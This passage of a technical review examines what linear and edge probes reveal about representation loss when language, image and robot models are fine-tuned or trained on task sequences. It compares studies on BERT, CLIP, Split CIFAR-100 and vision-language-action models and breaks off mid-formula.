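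Fine-tuning changed the representations mostly in the layers near the top. Merchant and colleagues measured this without labels by computing the similarity of each pair of tokens in the pretrained model and in the fine-tuned one, then correlating the two sets of similarities. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlation was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 of 12, while the parsing model departed from it at layer 4 or 5. Freezing the lower layers during MNLI training hardly reduced accuracy as long as the last two layers were still trained.

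Fine-tuning changed the representations of sentences from the fine-tuning dataset much more than those of sentences from Wikipedia. The table may therefore understate the losses, since its probes used sentences from other collections rather than from MNLI.

### Word order after longer training

Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on five GLUE tasks and trained a linear probe on one layer at a time. Their most revealing probe had to detect swaps of two neighbouring words in a sentence. Its accuracy fell most after fine-tuning on QQP, a set of 364,000 pairs of questions labelled for whether they mean the same thing. Here is the probe's accuracy, in percent, for three amounts of QQP training.

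| Layer | Pretrained | 7,000 pairs, five passes | 364,000 pairs, one pass | 364,000 pairs, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.6 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 55.5 |
| 7 | 75.9 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 63.3 |
| 11 | 82.4 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 55.4 |
| 12 | 83.2 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 54.1 |

After the longest training, layer 12 has lost 29.1 points, or 88% of its accuracy above chance. After 7,000 pairs, it has lost 5.7 points, or 17%, which is close to the worst relative losses that Merchant and colleagues found.

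A larger dataset gives the model more varied examples, but it also means more updates to the weights. To separate these effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues trained on 7,000 pairs for as many updates as one pass over the full dataset requires, or about 52 passes over the smaller set. At layer 12, the probe's accuracy was within 0.1 points of its accuracy on the full-data model. With 2,500 pairs the difference was 1.8 points, and the same experiment on MNLI gave similarly small gaps. The number of updates therefore explains most of the effect of dataset size. Mehrafarin and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat every experiment, but results varied by no more than about a point in those they repeated.

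The kind of task also matters, somewhat more than their emphasis on dataset size suggests. Training on all 67,000 sentences of SST-2, which labels film reviews as positive or negative, lowered the score at layer 12 by 5.8 points. Training on only 7,000 MNLI pairs lowered it by 8.8. Training on CoLA, which labels sentences as grammatically acceptable or not, raised it by 6.2. A model can use word order to judge grammar, so training on CoLA favors keeping that information at the top of the model.

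### Why the two studies disagree

Both groups fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, which allows a closer comparison. Their models all reached about 83% accuracy on the task. The largest drop for Merchant and colleagues was 2.2 points, whereas the word-order probe lost 19.5 points at layer 12. Longer training can't explain much of this difference, since the word-order probe had already lost 17.4 points after a single pass over MNLI.

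The choice of property is part of the explanation. A probe that saw only BERT's input embeddings, the vectors for individual words before any layer has processed them, still scored 88.5 on parts of speech, so most of the information needed is in the word itself. By contrast, a linear probe hardly detects a swap of neighbouring words at layer 2, even in the pretrained model. The layers above have to detect the swap from context, and changes to their weights can prevent this.

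The two designs also differed in which layers each probe could use. Merchant and colleagues used edge probing, the procedure from *What do you learn from context?* (2019). *A Matter of Framing* (2020) describes this setup as combining the layers with a trainable weight for each. Such a probe can draw on whichever layer still holds the property, so a loss confined to the top layers may not affect its score. Mehrafarin and colleagues tested each layer separately, but access to more layers would not necessarily have removed the loss, because even the best of the four layers in the QQP table reaches only 63.3% after the longest training, 20 points below the pretrained model's best.

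Edge probes are also stronger than linear probes because they use a small neural network. If fine-tuning left a property present but no longer linearly decodable, a linear probe's score would fall, but an edge probe's might not. Neither study ran the other's probe on its own models, so it is unknown how much of the difference between their results comes from the property tested, the layer, or the strength of the probe.

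Finally, a part-of-speech probe uses the state of the word being tagged, but a sentence-level probe needs a single vector for the whole sentence, and researchers have to choose how to produce it, a step called pooling. They can take the state of a special marker at the start of the input, which BERT's classification head also uses, or average the states of all tokens. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) tried both on three models in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. These are the average changes in word-order accuracy over layers 7 to 12, in points.

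| Model | CoLA, first token | CoLA, average | SST-2, first token | SST-2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

Most of the probing gain from fine-tuning on CoLA disappears when the probe reads the average of the token states instead of the first token. Probing the pretrained model's averaged states usually worked as well as fine-tuning the model and probing the first token. The information was already spread over the other tokens, and fine-tuning had collected it in the first. Mosbach and colleagues found support for this in RoBERTa's attention. When they fine-tuned on CoLA using the first token, that token attended to a wider range of words in the last three layers, but its attention changed little when they fine-tuned on the average instead.

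Averaging does not always make the changes smaller. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned on SST-2, a probe for whether two clauses had switched places lost 0.6 points when it read the first token and 3.8 when it read the average. The first token may have held little of this information before fine-tuning, since RoBERTa's pretraining has no sentence-level task and the token already did poorly on this test. A small drop can therefore mean that the pretrained model never kept the information where the probe was reading. Mehrafarin and colleagues fed the first token to the classifier during fine-tuning but did not specify what their probes read, so it is unclear how much pooling contributed to the 29-point fall.

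### Loss at the top and redundancy below

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, repeated the layer-by-layer comparison for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They fine-tuned each model on six GLUE tasks, three times per task, and used linear probes for parts of speech, phrase boundaries and word meaning, with a control task to check for memorisation. BERT kept these properties intact up to layer 9 on most tasks. In RoBERTa and XLNet the decline began around layer 5, and accuracy in the upper layers fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. Yet at the best layer, all the fine-tuned models came within 2% of the pretrained score, so the measured damage depends on which layer is probed.

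Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, used a more sensitive measure called minimum description length. Imagine sending the correct labels to someone who already has the hidden states. For 49 equally likely grammatical relations, each label costs log₂ 49, or about 5.6 bits. A probe that predicts the labels well makes the message shorter, and it saves more if it learns from few examples. With N labels and K classes, the score is

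compression = N · log₂ K / (length of the message with the probe)

and a compression of 1 means that the probe saves nothing. Fayyaz and colleagues measured compression for grammatical relations before and after fine-tuning on MNLI.

| Model | Top layer before | Top layer after | Best layer before | Best layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.06 | 9.76 | 15.25 | 13.81 |
| XLNet | 7.26 | 3.08 | 14.13 | 13.54 |
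| ELECTRA | 13.62 | 11.98 | 16.15 | 15.15 |

After fine-tuning, the number of bits needed to encode each label from XLNet's top layer rises from about 0.8 to 1.8. XLNet loses by far the most information when the models are compared at their top layers, but when they are compared at their best layers, it loses the least and BERT loses the most. A claim that one model loses more information than another is therefore meaningless unless it names the layer. XLNet's top layer may change so much because, judging by its pretrained scores, it held little information about grammar before fine-tuning. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that such layers are freer to change.

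Fayyaz and colleagues also warn against using edge probing's learned weights to locate information. XLNet's input embeddings are much smaller in magnitude than its later states, so a probe may give them a large weight just to compensate for the difference in scale. That weight could be mistaken for evidence that the probe relies on the embeddings.

Durrani and colleagues describe linguistic knowledge as moving to the lower layers during fine-tuning. Part of their evidence comes from individual neurons, which are single numbers in the hidden states. They ranked all of a network's neurons by how much a part-of-speech probe relied on them, then trained new probes on only the top or bottom 5%, about 500 neurons. In pretrained XLNet, probes trained on the bottom 5% reached 91.2% accuracy. After fine-tuning on QNLI, a question-answering task, the bottom 5% gave only 10.3%, while the top 5% still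 gave 94.7%. In BERT, accuracy from the bottom 5% fell only from 94.9% to 94.6%.

The lower layers probably already held the information, and fine-tuning removed the extra copies above them rather than moving it down. If the information had moved, the lower layers should have improved, but in the scores that Fayyaz and colleagues report for grammatical relations, no layer gained more than 0.05. A refitted probe at the right layer can still score well after the extra copies are gone, though further training may damage the network more easily.

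In a second experiment, Durrani and colleagues removed either the top or bottom six layers from each model and fine-tuned the rest. XLNet's score on MNLI fell from 86.0% to 83.5% without its top six layers and to 68.1% without its bottom six. BERT depended less on its bottom six layers, and its score fell from 84.0% to 78.4% without them. Durrani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the tasks need the linguistic information in the lower layers. But removing the lower layers also gives every later layer an input unlike those it was trained on, so the result doesn't show that the loss of linguistic information caused the drop.

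### Related tasks help and opposed tasks hurt

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, directly examined how the hidden states are arranged. For a labelling task, their method groups the states into non-overlapping clusters that each contain only one label. If there are as many clusters as labels, straight boundaries can separate the labels. They then measured the gap between each pair of clusters.

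One experiment tested how fine-tuning a model on one property affects its representation of another. The property measured was the function of a preposition, such as whether "at" marks a place or a time, with 40 possible labels.

| Fine-tuned on | Labels that moved apart | Labels that moved closer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 87.75% |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | 89.58% |
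| Preposition role, a related task | 27 | 13 | 88.53% |
| Parts of speech | 0 | 40 | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives every preposition the same label, so fine-tuning on it rewards the model for treating prepositions alike. The result is a mild form of neural collapse. All 40 labels in the probing task moved closer to their neighbours, and a two-layer neural probe lost 4.5 points. Linear boundaries could still separate the labels perfectly in the data used to find the clusters, but the smaller distances between labels make it harder for a probe to learn boundaries that also work for new sentences.

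Fine-tuning a model on a property can even lower a probe's accuracy on that property. When Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned a smaller BERT on preposition function and then probed it for the same property, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.1%, the only such drop in their experiments. The correlation between the arrangements of labels in the training and test sentences also fell, from 0.82 to 0.44. Overfitting is a more natural explanation than forgetting, since the model had just been trained on the task.

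Fine-tuning preserved much of the original geometry, even in the upper layers, where the network changed most. In those layers of BERT-base, the distances between labels after fine-tuning still had a correlation above 0.5 with the original distances.

### Transfer probes and representational collapse

Researchers can also test whether a fine-tuned model's representations are still useful for other tasks, which doesn't require choosing linguistic properties in advance. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained a linear layer on it for each of six other GLUE tasks. They define representational collapse as the degradation of generalisable representations during fine-tuning. The term refers to a loss of usefulness, not to a particular geometry as "neural collapse" does.

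Their remedy, R3F, discourages the model from changing its predictions when the input changes slightly. It adds a penalty to the task's usual loss:

L + λ · KL_S( p(x) ‖ p(x + z) )

Here p(x) is the model's prediction for input x, z is small random noise, KL_S is a symmetric measure of how far apart two predictions are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A variant, R4F, also limits how much the classifier can magnify a difference between two representations. On each of the six tasks, either the original method or R4F gave the best transfer score, and ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst. When Aghajanyan and colleagues trained on four tasks in sequence and repeated the cycle three times, R4F also preserved the quality of the representations better than ordinary fine-tuning.

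Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, tackle the representations directly. Their method, REPINA, penalises fine-tuning to the extent that the old states are no longer recoverable from the new ones:

R = min over φ of Σ ‖ f_old(x) − φ(f_new(x)) ‖²

The function φ is fitted to reconstruct the old state from the new one. If fine-tuning doubles every number, a φ that halves them brings the penalty to zero. If fine-tuning sets one number to zero for every input, no φ can restore it unless the other numbers contain the same information. In effect, φ is a probe refitted during training to predict the whole old representation. A strict version of REPINA requires φ to leave the state unchanged, and a looser one uses a small neural network for φ.

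Razdaibiedina and colleagues fine-tuned a large BERT on eight tasks in turn and trained linear layers for the other 12 of their 13 tasks.

| Fine-tuning method | Average transfer score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.4 |
| R3F | 38.5 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 43.2 |
| Top layers randomised before fine-tuning | 44.0 |
| REPINA, strict | 48.1 |
| REPINA, small network | 47.1 |

Both versions of REPINA beat ordinary fine-tuning on average across the 13 tasks, so at least some of the damage can be avoided without making the model worse at its new task. R3F did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, contrary to what Aghajanyan and colleagues had found. The later study used a different model, at most 10,000 examples for the largest datasets, and the same learning rate for every method. Any of these could explain the difference.

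Randomising the top layers destroys whatever pretraining had put there, yet it gave better transfer than ordinary fine-tuning. A high transfer score therefore does not necessarily mean that old information survived. It may only mean that the new features suit a broad range of tasks. Both groups used transfer probes to compare methods with each other but did not include the untouched pretrained model, so the scores do not show how much each method lost.

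Razdaibiedina and colleagues also tried to measure collapse without extra tasks, by how widely the states spread out. The fine-tuned states occupied only about 20 dimensions. Over those dimensions, the strict version of REPINA produced a wider spread than ordinary fine-tuning (22 against 14 on their scale). The small-network version did not (13), yet it transferred almost as well, so spread alone is a poor substitute for a probe.

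### Newer models

More recent studies probe current models layer by layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) summarizes the usual account of BERT, in which lower layers hold surface features, middle layers syntax and upper layers meaning. It also cites evidence that newer models such as Llama shift to abstract features in earlier layers. Findings about specific BERT layers therefore do not transfer directly to the same layers in newer models.

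In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests) versions of small models. The task was to identify who leaves in sentences like "John told Mary to leave" (Mary) and "John promised Mary to leave" (John). They wrote 48 such items in English, Chinese and German. For each model, they recorded the model's own accuracy and the accuracy of the best linear probe at any layer.

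| Model | Own answers, base | Own answers, tuned | Best probe, base | Best probe, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 59.4% | 51.0% | 93.8% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 57.3% | 51.0% | 81.2% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 66.7% |

After fine-tuning, the models' own answers got worse in all three families, while probe accuracy fell by five items in Qwen3 and nine in Llama but rose in Gemma. The tuned Qwen3 model answers at chance, but a probe still gets five in six items right, which looks like output forgetting with a smaller loss in the representations. The test set is too small to conclude much about Llama and Gemma. Guessing on 48 items has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the best of dozens of useless probes could well score in the 60s. Llama's 62.5% after tuning and both of Gemma's scores are therefore compatible with no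 readable information.

Fine-tuning also changed the upper layers most in a speech model. *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) fine-tuned a 24-layer speech encoder to transcribe Garhwali, an Indian language, and trained a linear probe to transcribe from each layer. Fine-tuning reduced the probe's word error rate by 9 points at layer 4 and by 53 at layer 24. The experiment used a single training run. It tested only the newly learned task, so it shows where fine-tuning added information but does not measure what it removed.

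### What a drop at one layer can establish

If a refitted linear probe does worse after fine-tuning, a linear classifier can extract less information from that layer with the pooling and number of labelled examples used. This matters in practice at the top layer, where developers who reuse a frozen encoder usually attach a linear head. After the encoder had been fine-tuned for a long time on QQP, such a head could hardly use word order. Developers would do better to take their features from a middle layer.

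The same drop is weak evidence about the rest of the network. If a probe on a lower layer still scores almost as well as before fine-tuning, as in RoBERTa and XLNet, the network still computes the property and then discards it or changes its form. If probes get worse at every tested layer above the lowest, as with word order after fine-tuning on QQP, the computation itself has probably weakened, although the property may also have taken a form that only a nonlinear probe can read. Mosbach and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether fine-tuning removes the knowledge or only makes it no longer linearly separable.

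They did find independent evidence that the representations had changed. They attached the original word-prediction heads of BERT and RoBERTa to the fine-tuned encoders without retraining them, so each head served as a fixed probe. The heads' predictions became worse because of changes in the last layers, and they worsened more after fine-tuning on SST-2 than on CoLA. But a fixed probe also fails when the information is still present and has only been rearranged.

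Determining whether fine-tuning erased information or only rearranged it requires training the model further. Mehrafarin and colleagues came closest to doing this by fine-tuning BERT on one task after another. Fine-tuning on SST-2 lowered the word-order score, and then fine-tuning on CoLA raised it to the level that CoLA produces in a fresh BERT. QQP also lowered the score, but fine-tuning on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset a hundred times smaller, did not restore it. They describe the first loss as recoverable and the second as much less so. However, CoLA's labels can teach a model about word order from scratch, and a small paraphrase task does not reward recovering it. A proper relearning test would train the QQP model on the word-order task itself and compare how quickly it learns with a network that had never learned word order.

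## Linear probes on image models and on models trained on a sequence of tasks

Image classifiers are small enough for researchers to train dozens from scratch, so they can run the never-learned control, which takes far more compute for language models. Much of this work belongs to continual learning, the study of networks that train on a sequence of tasks without returning to earlier data. One common benchmark, Split CIFAR-100, divides 100 classes of small images into ten tasks of ten classes each. The tasks share one network body, which computes the features, and each task usually has its own output layer, or head. At the end of the sequence, the first task's head is still in place, but training on the other nine tasks has changed the features it receives.

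### Large losses at the output, small losses in the features

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues trained an 18-layer network in this way. Right after learning the first task, it classified that task's images with 82.2% accuracy. The table shows its accuracy on the first task after training on all ten, with either the original head or a refitted linear probe. Guessing would give 10%.

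| Training method | Original head | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| Ordinary training, network four times as wide | 21.2% | 70.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay, 5 stored images per class | 52.1% | 74.2% |
| Replay, 20 stored images per class | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Learning without Forgetting penalises changes to the outputs of the network's older heads, and replay adds a few stored images from earlier tasks to the training data. Replay with 20 images per class beats ordinary training by 40.5 points when measured with the original heads, but by only 11.2 points when measured with probes. Widening the network raises probe accuracy by 5.7 points, although it seems to give no benefit at the output.

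In a second experiment, Davari and colleagues measured forgetting by layer in a network trained on five classes and then on five others. Output accuracy on the first five fell from about 85% to 63.6%, while the accuracy of a linear probe refitted on the last block of layers fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Probe accuracy on the two earliest blocks rose by about a percentage point. An earlier study had reported extreme forgetting in the upper layers of the same kind of network, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between two sets of features that runs from 0 to 1. CKA for the last block was only 0.22. Features can therefore change greatly by this measure while a linear probe still recovers most of the old information.

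Davari and colleagues also tried to restore performance on the first task without further training the network. They had trained it with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of other images away. At the end of the sequence, they averaged the features of five images per class and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. This gave 48.0% accuracy on the first task. They concluded that representations under ordinary training often lose very little and keep the critical information about old tasks.

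One of their own results suggests that later tasks also taught the network features that help with the first one. When the network saw each image only once, its output accuracy on the first task was 18.6% right after training on that task, but a probe fitted after all ten tasks reached 39.8%. An undertrained head could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. A probe cannot distinguish features learned later from remembered ones.

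### Loss relative to what the task had added

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, built their reply on this point. They divided 100 classes of photograph into 20 tasks of five classes, set one task aside, and trained an 18-layer network on the other 19. Probe accuracy on the sixth task rose even before the network had trained on it, because earlier tasks had taught it features that carried over. The sixth task therefore had less to add to the features than to its untrained head, and less to lose. Hess and colleagues correct for this by dividing the loss by the gain:

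relative forgetting = (accuracy right after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy right after the task − accuracy just before it)

Here is an illustrative task with five classes, where guessing gives 20%.

| | Before the task | Right after it | After later tasks | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe | 60% | 70% | 61% | 9 points | 9/10 = 90% |
| Output | 20% | 70% | 25% | 45 points | 45/50 = 90% |

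The features and the output have both lost nine tenths of what they gained from the task, even though the output appears to forget five times as much. Hess and colleagues found this pattern in their real networks, where the features and the output both lost nearly all of their gains on all but the first few tasks.

For the first few tasks, relative forgetting in the features levelled off well below 100%. This could mean that early knowledge is more durable, or that the network keeps learning the same things from later tasks. To find out, Hess and colleagues trained a control network for each of the first nine tasks, using the same sequence without that task. Right after a task, the probe on the network that had learned it scored 11.9 to 23.4 points higher than the probe on the control. By the end of the sequence, the gap was only 0.1 to 2.3 points. For the first task it shrank from 23.4 points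 to 0.1, so the apparent durability came from the later tasks.

Relative forgetting can miss losses that the control reveals. Suppose a probe for the first task scores 40% on an untrained network, 70% after training on that task and 60% at the end of the sequence. Relative forgetting is then 33%, which suggests substantial retention. But if a control network that skipped the task also ends at 60%, the probe no longer recovers anything specific to the task. Relative forgetting is also unstable when a task adds little. If the gain is two points, an error of one point in the final score changes relative forgetting by 50 percentage points.

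The average lead over the control across the nine tasks fell from 15.4 points to 1.0. All nine final differences are positive, so a small lead may remain, but Hess and colleagues consider the errors too large to tell. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) probed the fifth task of Split CIFAR-100 and also found that accuracy quickly fell to its level before the model trained on that task.

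The two groups' results are compatible. Davari and colleagues show that a network's features remain useful for an old task, which matters to anyone who can attach a new head. Hess and colleagues show that most of this usefulness doesn't come from having learned the task. Their finding is the relevant one for whether knowledge has left the representations, but it covers only what a linear probe can read from the features that feed the heads. Neither study retrained the whole network on an old task against a control, so the weights may still hold traces that would speed up relearning.

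Hess and colleagues also measured how much the forgotten features would have helped a probe. They saved a copy of the network after every task and fitted one probe to the combined features of all the copies, which preserved what the single network had learned and later forgotten. On the held-out task, this probe scored 36.5 points above a probe on an untrained network, compared with 24.9 points for a probe on the single network. The advantage remained when they reduced the combined features to the original number of dimensions.

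Starting from a pretrained network did not prevent the loss. Hess and colleagues repeated the sequence with weights pretrained on ImageNet, which includes all the classes in their tasks. The features were good for every task at first, but quickly became less general. They suggest that training overwrites these broad features and that a task with five classes can't teach them again.

Methods for preventing forgetting differ more when compared against the control than when compared by probe accuracy alone. In the experiments of Hess and colleagues, Learning without Forgetting preserved some of the lead on the sixth task. Replay preserved little of it by the end, even with 100 stored images per class. Storing more images did, however, make the features more useful for the held-out task.

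### The "accessibility collapse" argument

Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, revive the view that networks mostly keep old knowledge but lose access to it. They distinguish three levels, which they call storage, representation and accessibility. After ordinary training on the ten tasks of Split CIFAR-100, output accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero. Guessing among the first task's ten classes would give 10%, so the network was probably choosing among the classes of later tasks too. They then froze the network and trained a new linear head on the first task, and this head reached 41.5% accuracy. They also fitted probes to four groups of layers.

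| Layers | Probe after the first task | Probe after all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (lowest) | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| Group 2 | 64.0% | 66.3% |
| Group 3 | 60.5% | 60.3% |
| Group 4 (highest) | 61.6% | 46.8% |

The scores show that a linear readout can still separate the first task's classes well above chance, and that the loss in accuracy is concentrated in the layers near the top. They don't establish that the network retains what it learned from the first task, because the study has no control network trained without that task. The lowest layers became more useful for the first task while the network trained on nine others, so at least some of the information the probe uses there is general. The controls of Hess and colleagues closely matched the original networks, so a network never trained on the first task might score nearly as well.

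The evidence for the storage level is even weaker. Trivedi and Melwani show that copies of the network saved after each task keep their accuracy, but this would be true of any saved file and isn't evidence about the final network. They also tried to restore the first task by moving the final weights in the direction they had moved during training on that task, but accuracy stayed near chance. The 75.7% recovery rate they report is based on an original accuracy of 54.8%, but another of their tables gives 63.0%, which would lower the rate to 66%.

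*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) separates rearrangement from loss more directly, by applying a linear correction to the changed features and measuring how much of the probe's accuracy on the old task returns. Most of the lost accuracy returned, but some remained missing under every training method except Learning without Forgetting. Much of the damage was therefore a linear rearrangement, and the rest was either actual loss or a change that no linear map could undo. Deliberate removal can leave a similar gap between output and features. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), four methods for making an image classifier forget a class cut its output accuracy on that class to about 0%, but refitted probes still scored 70% to 83%.

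### Fine-tuning a pretrained image model

In continual-learning benchmarks, a model learns a series of small, similar tasks, but developers more often start with a model pretrained on millions of images and fine-tune it once. Kumar and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that full fine-tuning distorts pretrained features, compared full fine-tuning with training only a linear head on the frozen model. They used ten datasets that pair ordinary test images with a shifted set, such as sketches instead of photographs.

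| | Images like the training data | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear head on the frozen model | 82.9% | 66.2% |

Training the head first and then the whole network combined the advantages of the frozen model and full fine-tuning. It beat full fine-tuning by about one point on familiar images and ten on shifted ones, and changed the features 10 to 100 times less. The frozen model lost its advantage when its pretrained features were weaker or when the shifted images closely resembled the training images.

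These scores show that the pretrained features supported more accurate predictions on unfamiliar images than the fine-tuned network made. They don't measure how much information the features lost in fine-tuning, because the network's head was fitted only to familiar images. Refitting the head on the unfamiliar images might have recovered part of the seven-point gap.

In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023), Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues did refit the probes, and tested entirely different classes. They mainly studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. It can classify an image without further training: it encodes the name of each class and chooses the one whose text vector best matches the image's vector. Its accuracy at this is called zero-shot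 accuracy.

Zero-shot accuracy has the same weakness as a fixed probe, because the text vectors act as a classifier fitted to the original image features. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore measure concept forgetting, their name for representation forgetting on a dataset not used for fine-tuning.

They fine-tuned CLIP on ten tasks, including cars, textures, satellite images, traffic signs and house numbers, and probed each fine-tuned model on up to eight other datasets. The table averages their results over the ten tasks. Changes are in points of accuracy after refitting the probe, and negative numbers are losses. The first six rows are existing methods, and the last two are their own.

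| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy on the new task | Change on other datasets | Change after training on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.9% | −4.4 | −11.1 |
| Head first, then everything | 91.6% | −2.6 | −8.7 |
| Both encoders, CLIP's original type of loss | 92.2% | −5.1 | −10.7 |
| Both encoders, classification loss | 91.7% | −3.9 | −10.4 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 90.8% | −1.6 | −2.8 |
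| Penalty on weight changes, head first | 90.7% | +0.3 | −2.1 |
| Penalty on feature changes | 92.0% | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Penalty on feature changes, head first | 91.7% | +0.9 | −0.3 |

Training the head first nearly eliminates feature changes in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, but here it prevents less than half of the average loss. How much a model loses depends heavily on the new task. Models lost 11.1 points after standard fine-tuning on house numbers and 8.8 after handwritten digits, but only 1.3 after the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The number of classes doesn't fully explain the difference, because models lost only 1.6 points after fine-tuning on a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles. Digits have little in common with the other datasets, so training on them does less to preserve the features those datasets need.

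The penalty on feature changes works by adding a term to the usual loss:

L + λ · (1/N) Σ ‖Φ_new(x) − Φ_old(x)‖²

Φ joins the features from several layers into one vector, N is the number of training images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising changes in the last layer alone did not work well. The penalty uses only images from the new task, but it also kept the features of images from other datasets close to the originals. Fine-tuning with the penalty matched standard fine-tuning on the new task, so most of the measured loss was avoidable.

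Perfectly preserved features would give a change of zero, so a positive change means that fine-tuning taught the model something useful for the other datasets. Each figure is therefore a gain minus a loss, and the loss of old features under standard fine-tuning may be larger than 4.4 points. These figures are also not relative losses as Hess and colleagues define them, because computing those would require probing an untrained CLIP as well.

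The same forgetting occurs in image models other than CLIP. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned four families of pretrained image model on ImageNet, and standard fine-tuning lowered average probe accuracy on five other datasets in every family. Within each family, larger models lost less accuracy. The smaller version of DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels, lost 2.7 points, and the larger one lost 1.9.

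### Models that see, talk and move robots

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model so that it can answer questions about pictures. In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one such model, LLaVA, on individual image datasets with its image encoder frozen. The model got worse at classifying images from other datasets and began answering with text related to the fine-tuning data, whatever the question. A probe on the frozen encoder would give the same score before and after fine-tuning, so the loss must lie in the later parts of the model.

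Vision-language-action models are vision-language models that developers have fine-tuned on recordings of robots performing tasks, so that they output movements. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that this training lowered the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. A model that could not see the picture but still answered "yes" or "no" would get about half the questions right, so the near-zero score suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. We can infer very little from it about what the model could still see.

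In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to sort ImageNet photographs into 100 classes using the visual features of OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA as released | 79.88% |
| After further robot fine-tuning | 77.48% |
| After the same fine-tuning with alignment | 82.13% |
| Separate vision model used for alignment | 87.31% |

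Further fine-tuning lowered the probe's score by only 2.4 points. OpenVLA had already gone through large-scale robot training before the first measurement, so this figure leaves out any loss from that stage. Measuring the full loss from turning a vision-language model into a robot model would require a probe on Prismatic, the vision-language model OpenVLA came from, and that result is missing.

Alignment adds a loss term that rewards similarity between OpenVLA's middle layers and the features of a separate vision model, the teacher. With alignment, the probe score is higher than it was before fine-tuning, so some of the information the probe recovers must be new. It probably came from the teacher.

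Kachaev and colleagues compared the behaviour of OpenVLA and Prismatic on a test in which the model is shown several boards with symbols and given the name of one. Both models had a 69% success rate on colours, but OpenVLA did worse on weather icons (32%, against 62% for Prismatic) and public information signs (24%, against 62%). They suggest that robot training preserves colour because robots need it to identify objects, while weather icons rarely appear in the recordings. Robot models are scored on where they put a carrot and vision-language models on their text answers, so response format may explain some of the difference. Aligning the model raised success on colour to 82% and on shape from 40% to 48%, but success on weather icons fell to 27%, so a better ImageNet probe score evidently does not restore the use of specific symbols.

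Other studies of robot models use measures that are easy to mistake for evidence of erasure. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports that standard robot fine-tuning lowered the CKA similarity of the model's text representations to 0.34 and describes them as destroyed. But the image classifier that Davari and colleagues probed lost only 5.7 points at a CKA of 0.22, so a low CKA alone doesn't show that representations were destroyed. In the robot study, freezing the pretrained part kept the representations intact, but a linear probe then found no more information about the robot's actions than before. *VLM4VLA* (2026) finds that a vision-language model's original visual features are insufficient for controlling a robot. Some change to the features is therefore part of learning the new task.

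Robot training usually makes the features more useful for robot tasks, though there are large exceptions. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) used the features to look up similar moments in recorded demonstrations. This lookup generally worked better after fine-tuning on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, but for the model π0 its score on LIBERO fell from 86.9% to 17.9%. The full model also has a separate component for producing actions, so a poor lookup score does not mean it fails at the task.

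Some of the lost language ability is recoverable without giving up the robot skills, at least for someone who still has the original model. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, started with PaliGemma, which answers 53.8% of questions correctly on a standard test about pictures. Two robot models built from it score 9.9% and 8.2%. Aissi and colleagues took the difference between the original and robot weights in each layer and split it into separate directions of change:

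W_merged = W_original + Σ αₖ σₖ uₖvₖᵀ

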